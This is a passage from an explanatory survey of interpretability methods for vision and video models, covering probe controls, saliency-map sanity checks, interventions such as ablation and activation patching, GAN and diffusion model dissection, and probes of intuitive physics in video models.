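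The shuffling result is more interesting because the network's own training loss got worse, but almost any damage to the activations could have that effect. A fairer test would also shuffle an equally large part of the activations that the probe does not rely on, and Li and colleagues report no such comparison. They acknowledge that they have not shown the same-object information causes better performance on other tasks.

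### Controls for the probe

The most basic comparison for a probe is with always answering "different". A convincing result also needs comparisons with the same probe trained on the raw pixels, on the activations of an untrained network of the same design, and on random labels.

Applying the same probe to the raw pixels shows whether the network has contributed anything. Burns and colleagues, for example, recovered some information about race from a count of the grey shades in an X-ray, so finding such information in a network trained to detect disease does not show that the network learned it. Probing an untrained network of the same design separates the effect of training from that of the design. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that small photographs were much easier to classify from the outputs of random, untrained filters than from raw pixels, so a researcher without this control might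 credit training with what the design achieved.

Random labels test the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed this control for language models. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they give each distinct word a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it occurs. Only a probe that learns these pairings itself can do well. They then calculate

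selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A probe that is much more accurate with real labels than with shuffled ones suggests that it is reading a property the network has made accessible. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an unusually clear case, in which the probe had to tell whether a running count was odd or even as networks processed sequences. It was right at least 99.97% of the time with real labels. With labels shuffled between sequences, its accuracy was between 49.8% and 50.2%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

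Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random parts of speech, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. Yet another test had suggested that, of the probes compared, this one contributed the least of its own. It probably scored well on random labels because activations usually identify the word, which lets a probe memorise the label assigned to it. A good probe can therefore have low selectivity because the activations are rich in information.

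Li and colleagues' quadratic probe needs such a control because W contains about 525,000 independent weights, given that DINOv2-Large describes each patch with 1,024 numbers. It is somewhat reassuring that Hewitt and Liang found probes of this form more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy on parts of speech. Li and colleagues report no test with random labels or an untrained network, but their MAE result partly makes up for this. MAE has nearly the same design as the other large transformers in the table, yet the same kind of probe barely beat the baseline on it. So neither the design nor the probe's size is enough to explain the 90.2% result.

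### Number and face units in untrained networks

Researchers who look for selective units face the same problem, because a network has so many units that, for almost any property, some will respond to it. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) reported units tuned to number in a network trained only to recognise objects. They showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots in three styles, with controls for properties such as total area. They counted a unit as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers but not between styles. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion, and these units resembled number-sensitive neurons in monkeys.

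*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) repeated the analysis on a network of the same design with random weights, and 12.8% of the units passed. *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) also found number-tuned units after shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained AlexNet.

Jang and colleagues think number-selective units may explain how newborn animals could have a sense of number without learning it. Zhang and Wu think the units are a statistical artifact. The original study used seven pictures for each combination of number and style. With 20 pictures per combination, the share of selective units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero.

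Neither observation quite settles what the units do. If they responded at random, about 1% would pass the test (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, for a difference between numbers and none for style or for the two combined), so 9.6% and 12.8% are too high to be chance alone. Larger samples also make the test stricter, because they reveal smaller effects of style, and a unit fails if any effect is detected. Even so, in a network that Zhang and Wu trained to name the number of dots, about 60% of units still passed with 100 pictures per combination. On either view, the original claim that training on object recognition created the number units is wrong.

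Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found something similar for faces. In AlexNets with random weights, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. At their significance threshold, chance would produce a few dozen at most. The units also responded more to faces in four new sets of images. They responded no more to scrambled faces than to other objects, so they were not just responding to an eye or a patch of skin. A classifier trained on one network's 465 face units separated faces from other pictures nearly as well as one that used the whole layer.

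Random weights can do this because they combine the image in tens of thousands of different ways, and a few happen to match a simple, consistent layout. Baek and colleagues found units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including a flower called gazania. Categories whose pictures clustered more tightly in the activations tended to have more of these units.

Counting face units would give a misleading picture of how training changed them. When Baek and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with labelled faces added, it had fewer face units than before training, but the remaining ones were more selective and detected faces better. Training on ImageNet alone, which contains faces but has no face category, made the units less selective.

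Untrained networks fail some of these tests. In *Challenging the Classical View*, a study of how networks recognise faces, a probe on the untrained network identified facial expressions only about 16% of the time, close to chance, when it had to generalise to a new viewing angle. Researchers have to run the untrained control because its result is hard to guess in advance. In Zhou and colleagues' scene network, the existence of object units is weaker evidence of learning than their close match to the objects that best distinguish scenes, since nothing about random weights would favour those objects.

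### Heat maps that ignore the network

The same logic applies to saliency maps, which are heat maps that are supposed to show which parts of a picture led to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient ∂S/∂x, which is how much a slight change in each pixel x would change the score S for a category. Guided backpropagation modifies this calculation by discarding negative values at each layer, which produces much cleaner pictures.

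Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of an ImageNet classifier with random ones in 17 stages, from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from the plain gradient changed substantially, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights areas using the last convolutional layer. But the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even after all the learned weights had been replaced. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness using a fixed formula and no trained network.

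Other methods multiply the gradient by the picture itself. After many stages of randomisation, a bird was still visible in their maps, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. The bird remained visible because of the multiplication. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, the background pixels are zero and stay zero whatever they are multiplied by, so the digit still stands out.

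In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on random labels until they had memorised over 95% of the training set. The networks did no better than chance on new images, yet the guided backpropagation map for a picture of a zero still highlighted most of the digit. An analyst who saw only that map could easily believe that the network had recognised the zero.

According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed these tests. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes sensitivity to the weights as a necessary condition, but even a map of meaningless noise could meet it if the noise depended on the weights. Researchers still use the test for newer designs. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly once all the blocks had random weights.

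These results also affect two earlier cases. In simple networks, one version of the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their horse pictures is equivalent to multiplying the picture by the gradient. Their conclusion about the copyright tag still holds because they also erased the tag and pasted it elsewhere. DINO's attention maps come directly from the network's calculation, and Caron and colleagues compared them with maps from a network with random weights, which scored just under half as high.

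### Present, absent and used

A probe that passes its controls shows that a layer contains accessible information about a property, at least for images like those in the test. The DINOv2 result is good evidence that training made it easier to tell which nearby patches belong together.

A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the information is absent. MAE did poorly on the same-object test, but Walmer and colleagues found object-shaped attention in it, and Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash tuned it to separate objects it had no masks for. The tuning worked far better when they kept the half of MAE that produces pictures. MAE's patches may therefore contain the information in a form that a quadratic probe cannot extract, because extracting it takes several more layers.

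A successful probe also does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues found that pairs of patches with high same-object scores also tended to exchange more attention, but the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.20. They take this as a sign that attention uses the information, but both quantities could also reflect something simpler, such as similar colour or texture. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed the highly selective units that linear probes identify as most important in image classifiers, and the classifiers' performance fell only slightly.

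## How can one show that a network uses what it represents?

The units that Hayne and colleagues removed carried information about image categories, but the classifiers worked almost as well without them. A system can contain information without using it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. A botanist can read the age from the rings, much as a probe reads a property from activations, but no part of the tree reads it.

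### Information, use and error

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished this natural information from representation, which requires a state to play a role in a system because of what it is about. Unlike natural information, a representation can be false, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains. A rock in the sun and a thermometer both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer can be wrong, because it has the function of showing the temperature. The philosopher Ruth Millikan held that a state's function is the effect that led evolution or learning to keep states of that kind. In a neural network, the obvious source of functions is training, which keeps changes that lower the loss.

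Harding (2023) turned these ideas into three criteria for language models, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises. Each corresponds to an experiment that researchers can also run on vision models.

| Condition | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about a property | Train a probe to read the property, with suitable controls |
| The network uses that information for its task | Change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted |
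| The activations can be wrong about the property | Find the network's mistakes, check whether the activations match the mistake or the truth, and see whether correcting them corrects the output |

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the conditions to a small circuit that compares pairs of inputs, such as two faces. One internal value indicates whether the faces have the same expression, and the circuit answers correctly only if that value is right. If the value indicates "same" for two different expressions and the answer is wrong, the false value helps to explain the error.

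*Representation in large language models* rejects the third condition as a criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that tying representation to one task makes the resulting claims less general. But errors are useful in experiments even if they are not part of the definition. When CLIP labels an apple "iPod" because of a paper sign, a state that represents the object should match the wrong label, while one that only reflects the apple's shape and colour should not.

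### Three kinds of intervention

The simplest intervention is ablation. Researchers set a unit's activation to zero, let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare the output with the original.

Steering moves the activations h along a chosen direction v:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how far the activations move along the direction v. Researchers can find v with a probe or by comparing the average activations for two groups of images. Park and colleagues used this method to make their diffusion model draw blue circles earlier in training than ordinary prompts could.

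Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. A researcher might run a classifier on a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat, then repeat the cat run with some of the activations copied from the dog run. If the answer changes to "dog", the copied activations were enough to change it. The test is informative only when the copied part is small, because copying everything that the later layers receive must produce the dog's answer, whatever the network represents.

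An intervention that changes a network's behaviour may have done so only by causing general damage, which was the doubt about shuffling the same-object information in DINOv2. The evidence is more convincing when the intervention produces a specific change that the researchers predicted and a random intervention of similar size does not.

### Trees and doors

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real photographs. The generators they studied produced scenes such as churches, bedrooms and conference rooms.

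A generator meets the first condition automatically. A layer's activations determine the finished picture, so they must contain information about whether it will include a tree. Bau and colleagues therefore asked how the generator encodes that information, and in particular whether a small set of units controls the trees and little else.

They first compared each unit's activation map with object outlines produced by a separate segmentation network. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with a Jaccard score of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. They used 1,000 images because the few that activate a unit most strongly can mislead. For example, people who looked at the 20 images that most activated one unit labelled it "sofa", but across the 1,000 images it matched ceilings more often.

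The researchers then forced sets of units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to their average activation where the object is present. They measured the effect as

δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

where s is the amount of the object that the segmentation network finds in the picture, and E is the average over pictures and positions. For each type of object, they searched for the 20 units, out of 512 in the layer, with the largest effect. Searching for a large effect makes it more likely to find one, but the same 20 units had to work in every picture.

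Switching off 20 units in an image generator removed most of the people, curtains or windows from its conference rooms. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator can't leave out objects that define a type of scene, because it has never learned an alternative. Chairs may also depend on more than 20 units. In the dining-room generator, 31 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables.

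Another experiment included the control that the DINOv2 study lacked. Researchers switched off 20 units that seemed to cause visible flaws in generated pictures. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement came from the choice of units and not from switching units off in general.

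A follow-up study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), removed trees from generated images of churches by turning off the units that represent trees. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The generator had not drawn those parts of the building in the original images, so the tree units do more than add green pixels to a finished picture. When these units are off, the later layers fill the gap with something that suits the scene.

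To add a door, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to the same values at one position in different church scenes. A door often appeared on a building, with a size, angle and material that matched it, but none appeared in the sky or on a tree. When they traced the change through later layers, it had a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky. So the later layers combine the door signal with information about its surroundings.

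Door activations in the middle of the sky probably never occurred in training, so the later layers may just have no learned response to that combination, rather than a learned rule about where doors belong. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the generator suppresses the signal.

### Moving an object inside Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg tested all but the error condition on a version of Stable Diffusion whose training included no depth data. For *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), they generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and kept the 617 suitable ones. Two other networks labelled the main object in each picture and the relative depth of every pixel. The researchers trained linear probes on 246 of the pictures and tested them on the other 371.

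They scored the object masks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the two areas are equal, a score of 0.85 means that 85% of each is shared.

| Where the probe read the activations | Object overlap (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoising network, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
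| Same network with random weights, step 15 (best result) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Image compressor, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image compressor, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The comparison with the random network shows that the probes alone could not produce these results. Stable Diffusion's compressor converts between full images and the smaller versions that the model denoises. Its poor results at step 5 suggest that the denoising network had computed the layout instead of reading it from the partly denoised picture. The picture still looked like noise to a person at that step, and the specialist depth network could not extract usable depth from it until step 11.

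To test whether the generator uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted each object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide. They then changed the activations until the probe's prediction matched the new mask:

h ← h − η · ∂L/∂h

This resembles the training formula, but it adjusts the activations h and leaves all weights unchanged. The prompt and the starting noise also stayed the same. L is the difference between the probe's prediction and the shifted mask.

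The median overlap between the shifted mask and the object in the new picture was 0.69, whereas it would have been 0.46 if the edits had done nothing. Similar edits to the depth information reduced the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63. General damage cannot easily explain these results, because it would not move an object towards a place the researchers picked at random.

Edits to the first five steps were enough to move an object, but late edits did not work, even though the probes were most accurate there. By then, the partly finished picture probably fixes the object's position. The late activations still carry information about the position, but the generator no longer seems to use it to decide where the object goes.

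Neither this study nor *GAN Dissection* tests the third condition, which is harder to apply to generators. A generator's activations precede the picture, so they cannot misreport it as a faulty thermometer misreports the temperature. They are more like a plan, which fails when the result turns out differently. A door signal that produces no door might count as such a failure, although the researchers inserted that signal themselves.

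### Rebuilding a circuit and naming its parts

Ablation and steering can show that some activations matter without showing how the network computes them. A stricter test is to explain how part of the network works, then build a replacement from that explanation. If the explanation omits something important, the replacement should behave differently from the original. Cammarata and colleagues used this test in 2020–2021 on curve detectors, units in an image classifier that respond to curved edges. They worked out how earlier units combine to detect a curve, then rebuilt the circuit by hand. The method requires detailed knowledge of each connection, so it is much harder to apply to an entire network.

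Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find meaningful parts automatically. They rewrite activations using a few entries from a large dictionary, as Fel, Wang and colleagues did for DINOv2. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) applied the method to DINOv3. For a patch with activations x, the autoencoder computes

f(x) = max(0, W₁(x − b₁) + b₂) and x̂ = W₂ f(x) + b₁

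The list f(x) has 16,384 numbers, one for each dictionary entry (called a feature). Training minimises the difference between x and the reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty that keeps most of the numbers in f(x) at zero.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on ImageNet activations without labels, then looked for the single feature that best matched each of 150 object categories in another collection. For 42% of the categories, the best feature reached an average precision of at least 0.3. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the figure was only 8%. Features of a related autoencoder matched heads, eyes and dorsal fins in pictures of fish.

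These matches show that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, a researcher could steer the network by adding a feature's column of W₂ to the activations, then check whether the output changes accordingly. There are two reasons to expect mixed results. The autoencoder's reconstruction missed 46% of the variation in the activations, and the network may depend on some of what was lost. Stevens and colleagues also cite an argument that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

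Strong claims about these dictionaries assume that a network's workings consist entirely of separate features, each with its own direction in the activations. According to the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, this is probably false, though weaker versions of the idea are probably true. If so, successful steering would show that one feature matters, but even a complete list of features would not fully explain the network.

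### How interventions can mislead

An ablation can make a unit seem to represent something when it does not. Suppose a network multiplies two activations, one that depends on the picture and one that is always 5. Setting the second to zero makes the product zero, even though the second activation carries no information about the picture. This happens because the unit is never zero in normal operation. Replacing its activation with the average, which is 5, would leave the output unchanged and avoid the false conclusion.

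Averages can cause the same problem. If a unit's value is always either 0 or 10, the later layers may never have received its average of 5 in training. Patching uses values that did occur, but it can produce combinations that never arose in training, such as a door signal with a patch of sky.

The opposite error occurs when other parts compensate for the one removed. Suppose two units both have an activation of 1 when a door should appear, and the network draws one whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Removing both eliminates the door. Because such compensation is possible, Hayne and colleagues' result does not prove that the classifiers ignored the selective units.

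Measuring the result of an edit can also introduce errors. The segmentation network in Bau and colleagues' study detected sky and buildings in pictures from an older bedroom generator, some of which were badly distorted. If an edit damages a picture, the network could therefore detect a new object that nobody would recognise there.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Interventions can also reveal differences between networks whose outputs match. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. Running a network once for each pixel produces the whole picture, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Each unit's activations across all positions also form a picture,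 so the researchers could see what every unit contributes.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which pictures to keep and a program then mutated and combined the networks that produced them. The process had no target picture. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by starting the same arrangement of layers from random weights and using ordinary gradient training to match the skull.

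In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or close one eye. In the gradient-trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the skull. The researchers chose illustrations that showed both networks at their best, and also published all the weight changes.

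They call the second kind of organisation a fractured, entangled representation. A formula for the V-shaped curve y = |x| shows what "fractured" means:

y = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x)

The curve is symmetrical when a = b = 1, but making it steeper on both sides requires two separate changes. y = k · |x| needs only one change, because it uses the same slope, k, on both sides. "Entangled" means that one change affects things that should be independent, as when changing a person's hair colour also changes the background leaves.

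The gradient-trained network might look disordered only when its units are examined one at a time, because an orderly feature can be spread across many of them. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked for patterns shared across units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The gradient-trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent under observation but differ under intervention.

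How a network is organised can affect its later learning. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026), two of Kumar's co-authors, repeatedly retrained networks on part of their inputs, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back to it. They measured how much the output for the remaining inputs deteriorated. It deteriorated substantially less in well-organised networks, both for the curve y = |x| and for pictures. The advantage depended on the new pattern fitting the network's existing organisation, and a change that was too large could still break it.

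### Does the skull tell us about large models?

The skull network trained on every pixel of one picture, so it could meet its objective without learning anything that would apply to another skull. A large image model trains on millions of different pictures, where reusing one mechanism may help much more. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might lead to a unified representation, but think it might also produce more fractured ones with a lower loss.

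The comparison also doesn't isolate the search method, because the evolved network differs in its wiring and history too. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept an evolved network's special wiring and retrained its other weights by gradient descent, which produced a partly organised network. They also found more order after removing redundant units from a gradient-trained network, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343, but only at certain depths. Their score for organisation counts the weights that can change without making the picture unrecognisable, so weights that barely affect the picture also raise the score.

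Human choice may not be essential either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but it lacked separate controls for features such as the mouth and eyes.

A change to the training objective can also help. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. This made activations more regular in networks that draw pictures. It also let a small transformer learning division modulo 97, in which whole numbers start again from 0 after 96, begin to solve new problems in about a twelfth of the training steps needed with a standard method alone. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote this paper, so its results are not independent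 of the original claim, but they do show that gradient training need not produce the disorder seen in the skull.

The evidence from large models is mostly behavioural. Kumar and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2025 image generator succeeded each time they asked for a man with an extra thumb on one hand, but failed each time they asked for an ape with an extra thumb. They take this as a hint that the model has separate procedures for the two cases, though it may just have had fewer pictures of ape hands to learn from. The skull experiment shows that networks with the same outputs can be organised very differently, so such examples cannot settle the question.

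*GAN Dissection* offers more direct evidence, though from a much smaller generator than today's. Gradient descent trained that network too, yet switching off one set of units removed trees from many different pictures and left the buildings intact. In this respect, the network is closer to the evolved skull than to the disordered one. The chairs in conference rooms are a less clear case, because no set of 20 units could remove them. A network may be well organised for some properties and fractured for others, so researchers would have to test a large model one property at a time.

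## Do video models learn how objects behave?

Object motion is a good property to test because physics predicts what should happen next. If a ball rolls behind a screen, it should still be there when the screen drops. Researchers have looked for regularities like this in video models by measuring their predictions, examining the clips they generate, reading their activations and disrupting their layers. The results conflict, partly because these methods measure different things.

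### Surprise at impossible events

Infants can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists use the violation-of-expectation method. They show babies an apparently impossible event, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and a matched possible event, and time how long they look at each. Babies tend to look longer at the impossible one, which suggests that they expected something else.

IntPhys, a benchmark of computer-generated clips, applies the method to video models. In its impossible clips, an object vanishes or appears, changes shape, or turns up somewhere its path could not have taken it, often after passing behind something. Each impossible clip has a possible counterpart that differs only at a single "breakpoint" frame (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, 2026), so colour and texture do not reveal which clip is impossible.

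Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used such clips in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. It has an encoder E, which turns frames into activations, and a predictor P, which estimates the activations of frames it has not received. The surprise at a given moment is the distance between the prediction and what the encoder computes once the frames arrive:

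S = ‖P(E(past frames)) − E(next frames)‖

"Surprise" here means only prediction error. The researchers averaged it over each clip and counted a pair as correct if the impossible clip had the higher average. V-JEPA got about 98% of IntPhys pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing, but only about 62% of pairs from InfLevel, a harder benchmark. Models that predict pixels were much closer to chance on IntPhys, probably because most of their error comes from unpredictable fine detail, so a missing ball adds relatively little.

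V-JEPA was given no labels for which clips were impossible, and the test used no trained probe, so the result is unusually direct evidence that the model's predictions follow some regularities in how objects behave. It doesn't show which regularities. The predictions could reflect a general pattern that objects persist, or a narrower one about what usually comes out from behind a screen.

### Generators outside their training range

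Researchers can test a video generator by examining the videos it produces. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on clips from a simple two-dimensional simulator, in which shapes moved at constant speed, collided or flew along a curve. Because the researchers made all the training clips, they knew exactly which speeds and sizes the models had trained on, whereas nobody outside Google knows this about Veo 3.

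The models accurately continued familiar kinds of clip from the first few frames. They also got better at new combinations of familiar elements as the training data covered more combinations. But their errors were much larger at speeds and sizes outside the training range, and neither bigger models nor more data fixed this. The models seemed to copy the closest training case instead of applying the law of motion.

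When the models matched a new clip to the closest training example, they prioritised colour, then size, then speed, and shape last. A model trained only on red balls and blue squares would therefore tend to continue a clip of a blue ball by turning the ball into a square. This order is backwards in terms of physics, since colour doesn't affect how an object moves, but it makes sense for a model trained to reproduce pixels. A wrong colour changes every pixel of the object, while a slightly wrong outline changes only a few.

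These models were trained from scratch on very plain pictures, and a generator trained on millions of varied videos might learn something more general. But the result shows that accurate motion on familiar clips is no evidence that a model has learned a general law, however large the test set.

### Running a generator backwards

Generated clips may also understate what a model has learned. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for signs of physical plausibility in the activations of the open generators Wan, CogVideoX and LTX.

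They first had to overcome a practical problem. A generator starts from noise, so it has no activations that belong to an existing clip from IntPhys. The researchers compressed each clip with the generator's own compressor and ran the denoising process in reverse. At each step, the model computes a velocity v, the direction in which it would move a partly denoised video Z. Subtracting a small step in that direction, instead of adding it, leads back towards noise:

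Z(earlier) = Z(later) − Δt · v(Z(later))

After 100 such steps, they had the noise from which the generator would produce approximately that clip, and the activations from each step. They averaged each block's activations over all patches and frames, then trained a linear probe to classify single clips as possible or impossible.

Probes on the smallest Wan model, taken halfway between noise and clip, were right 81.27% of the time across IntPhys and InfLevel. Probes on the ViT-L version of V-JEPA 2 were right 71.36% of the time. A linear probe on the compressed clips, before the generator had processed them, was right 50% of the time, which is chance. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the generator builds the information itself while denoising, and that such models hold more information than their videos show.

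The advantage over V-JEPA 2 is less clear than it looks, because both figures are averages over all the blocks of a network. Joseph and colleagues probed V-JEPA 2 layer by layer on IntPhys. Accuracy stayed near 50% for about the first third of the network, rose sharply to between 85% and 95%, then declined towards the output. If 8 of a network's 24 layers score 50% and the other 16 score 85%, the average is 73%, close to the 71.36% that Esmati and colleagues report. That agreement may be partly a coincidence, since their figure covers two benchmarks, but averaging does lower the score of a network that concentrates the information in some of its layers. Wan's best block reached 88.90%, which is within the range of V-JEPA 2's best layers.

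The best layer is the fairer measure of whether a network has the information at all, but the average shows how widely the network spreads it. In the generators, the information was readable at nearly every noise level and in most blocks after the first two.

All the models did much worse on IntPhys 2, a successor with realistic scenes and moving cameras, where both the generators and the networks trained for prediction scored between roughly 55% and 68%.

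### The probe changes the ranking

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared the same families of models using more than one kind of probe. A linear probe receives a single average of a clip's activations. An attentive probe receives the activations for every patch and moment and has its own attention layers, so it can compare what happened before and after an object was hidden.

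They used IntPhys 2 and minimal video pairs (MVP), in which two similar clips require opposite answers. A pair counts as correct only if the probe classifies both clips correctly, so guessing at random on each clip would score 25%. Each IntPhys 2 scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and both possible clips must score higher than both impossible ones. A random ranking achieves this one time in six, or 17%. The table gives the best layer for each network.

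| Network | MVP, linear (%) | MVP, attentive (%) | IntPhys 2, linear (%) | IntPhys 2, attentive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 94.4 | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2 | 92.5 | 36.6 | 58.8 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 91.9 | 31.4 | 73.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0 | 89.9 | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LTX (generator) | 50.2 | 83.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 |

The linear scores for V-JEPA on MVP are low but not below chance. A probe that gets each clip right 69% of the time, independently, would get both clips of a pair right about 48% of the time.

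The LTX generator comes first on MVP and second on IntPhys 2 with linear probes, but last on both with attentive probes. Esmati and colleagues used only linear probes, so part of the generators' lead in their study may reflect how the information is arranged rather than how much there is. The two studies used different versions of LTX, but over half of the MVP pairs come from InfLevel, so unrelated material alone does not explain the contrast.

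VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, has the highest attentive score on IntPhys 2, although models of this kind did poorly when Garrido and colleagues measured surprise. Evidently, a network trained on pixels can contain information about impossible events that is not reflected in its prediction error. However, the IntPhys 2 scores are imprecise because the test set has only 51 scenes. V-JEPA 2's score had a standard deviation of almost 12 points across three training runs.

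When Punzo and colleagues trained the attentive probes on random labels, the scores on MVP fell to between 9% and 17%. They fell below 25% because the two clips in a pair are so alike that a probe without useful information tends to give both the same answer, which is always wrong for one of them. The control rules out memorisation, but the probe may still have learned to detect impossible events from activations that only record where everything was at each moment.

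The researchers also shuffled the frames of the test clips. On MVP, this lowered the attentive scores by 14 to 49 points, so the order of events matters there. On IntPhys 2, shuffling made no difference to V-JEPA 2.1's attentive score of 60.8% in the run they tested, so that probe was not detecting an object's path through time.

### What the compressed clip already contains

Esmati and colleagues' argument that the generator builds the information depends on the 50% score for the compressed clips. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) tested that score with Wan's compressor and 360 IntPhys clips. Linear probes scored no better than about chance, even when their input kept the order of the frames and a coarse 4-by-4 grid of positions.

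He then calculated how much the compressed video changed from one frame to the next in each cell of the grid and discarded the sign, a fixed step that needed no training. A linear probe on these absolute changes picked the possible clip in 77.9% of pairs, and in 79.6% when it also received the original values. With shuffled labels, the same procedure exceeded 56.7% only one time in twenty.

Changes with opposite signs can cancel out when added. If an object appears in a cell and later vanishes, the cell's values might be 0, 1, 1 and 0. The changes are +1, 0 and −1, which add up to zero, the same total as for a cell that never changed. Without the signs, they add up to 2. A linear probe can weight and add the values, but it cannot take the absolute value of each change.

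The information was already in the input, because the generator received nothing else about the clip except a text prompt. Wan may have made that information much easier to read. Ghorbani's method was right only 62.1% of the time on single clips, so the generator's 81.27% probably reflects useful processing, although the two figures come from different sets of clips.

The finding also raises doubts about IntPhys as a test of physics. A calculation that cannot track a hidden ball gets nearly four in five pairs right with a probe trained on it. High probe scores on this benchmark may therefore reflect local flickers in the video more than anything like object permanence. V-JEPA's 98% is harder to explain this way because it involved no training on IntPhys labels. When Ghorbani tried an untrained score based only on the largest change, it was right exactly half the time.

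### Does the model show what its activations contain?

Researchers can extract a diffusion model's estimate of the finished result at every step of generation. If a probe on the activations predicts the outcome better than this estimate does, that could look like hidden knowledge. Ghorbani looked for such a case in models that generate several seconds of human movement from a sentence. These models output the positions of a body's joints, so a program can calculate exactly whether the body is balanced, whether it is off the ground and how fast it falls.

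The table shows results for one of these models a fifth of the way through denoising. The scores are R², the share of the variation in the final motion that each method predicts, where 1 is perfect. Balance is how far a point based on the body's position and speed lies inside or outside the area under the feet.

| Method | Balance | Fall rate of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated directly from the model's estimate | 0.784 | 0.152 |
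| Linear probe on one layer | 0.850 | 0.374 |
| Best tuned probe on the estimate | 0.889 | 0.351 |
| Best tuned probe on the layer | 0.863 | 0.427 |
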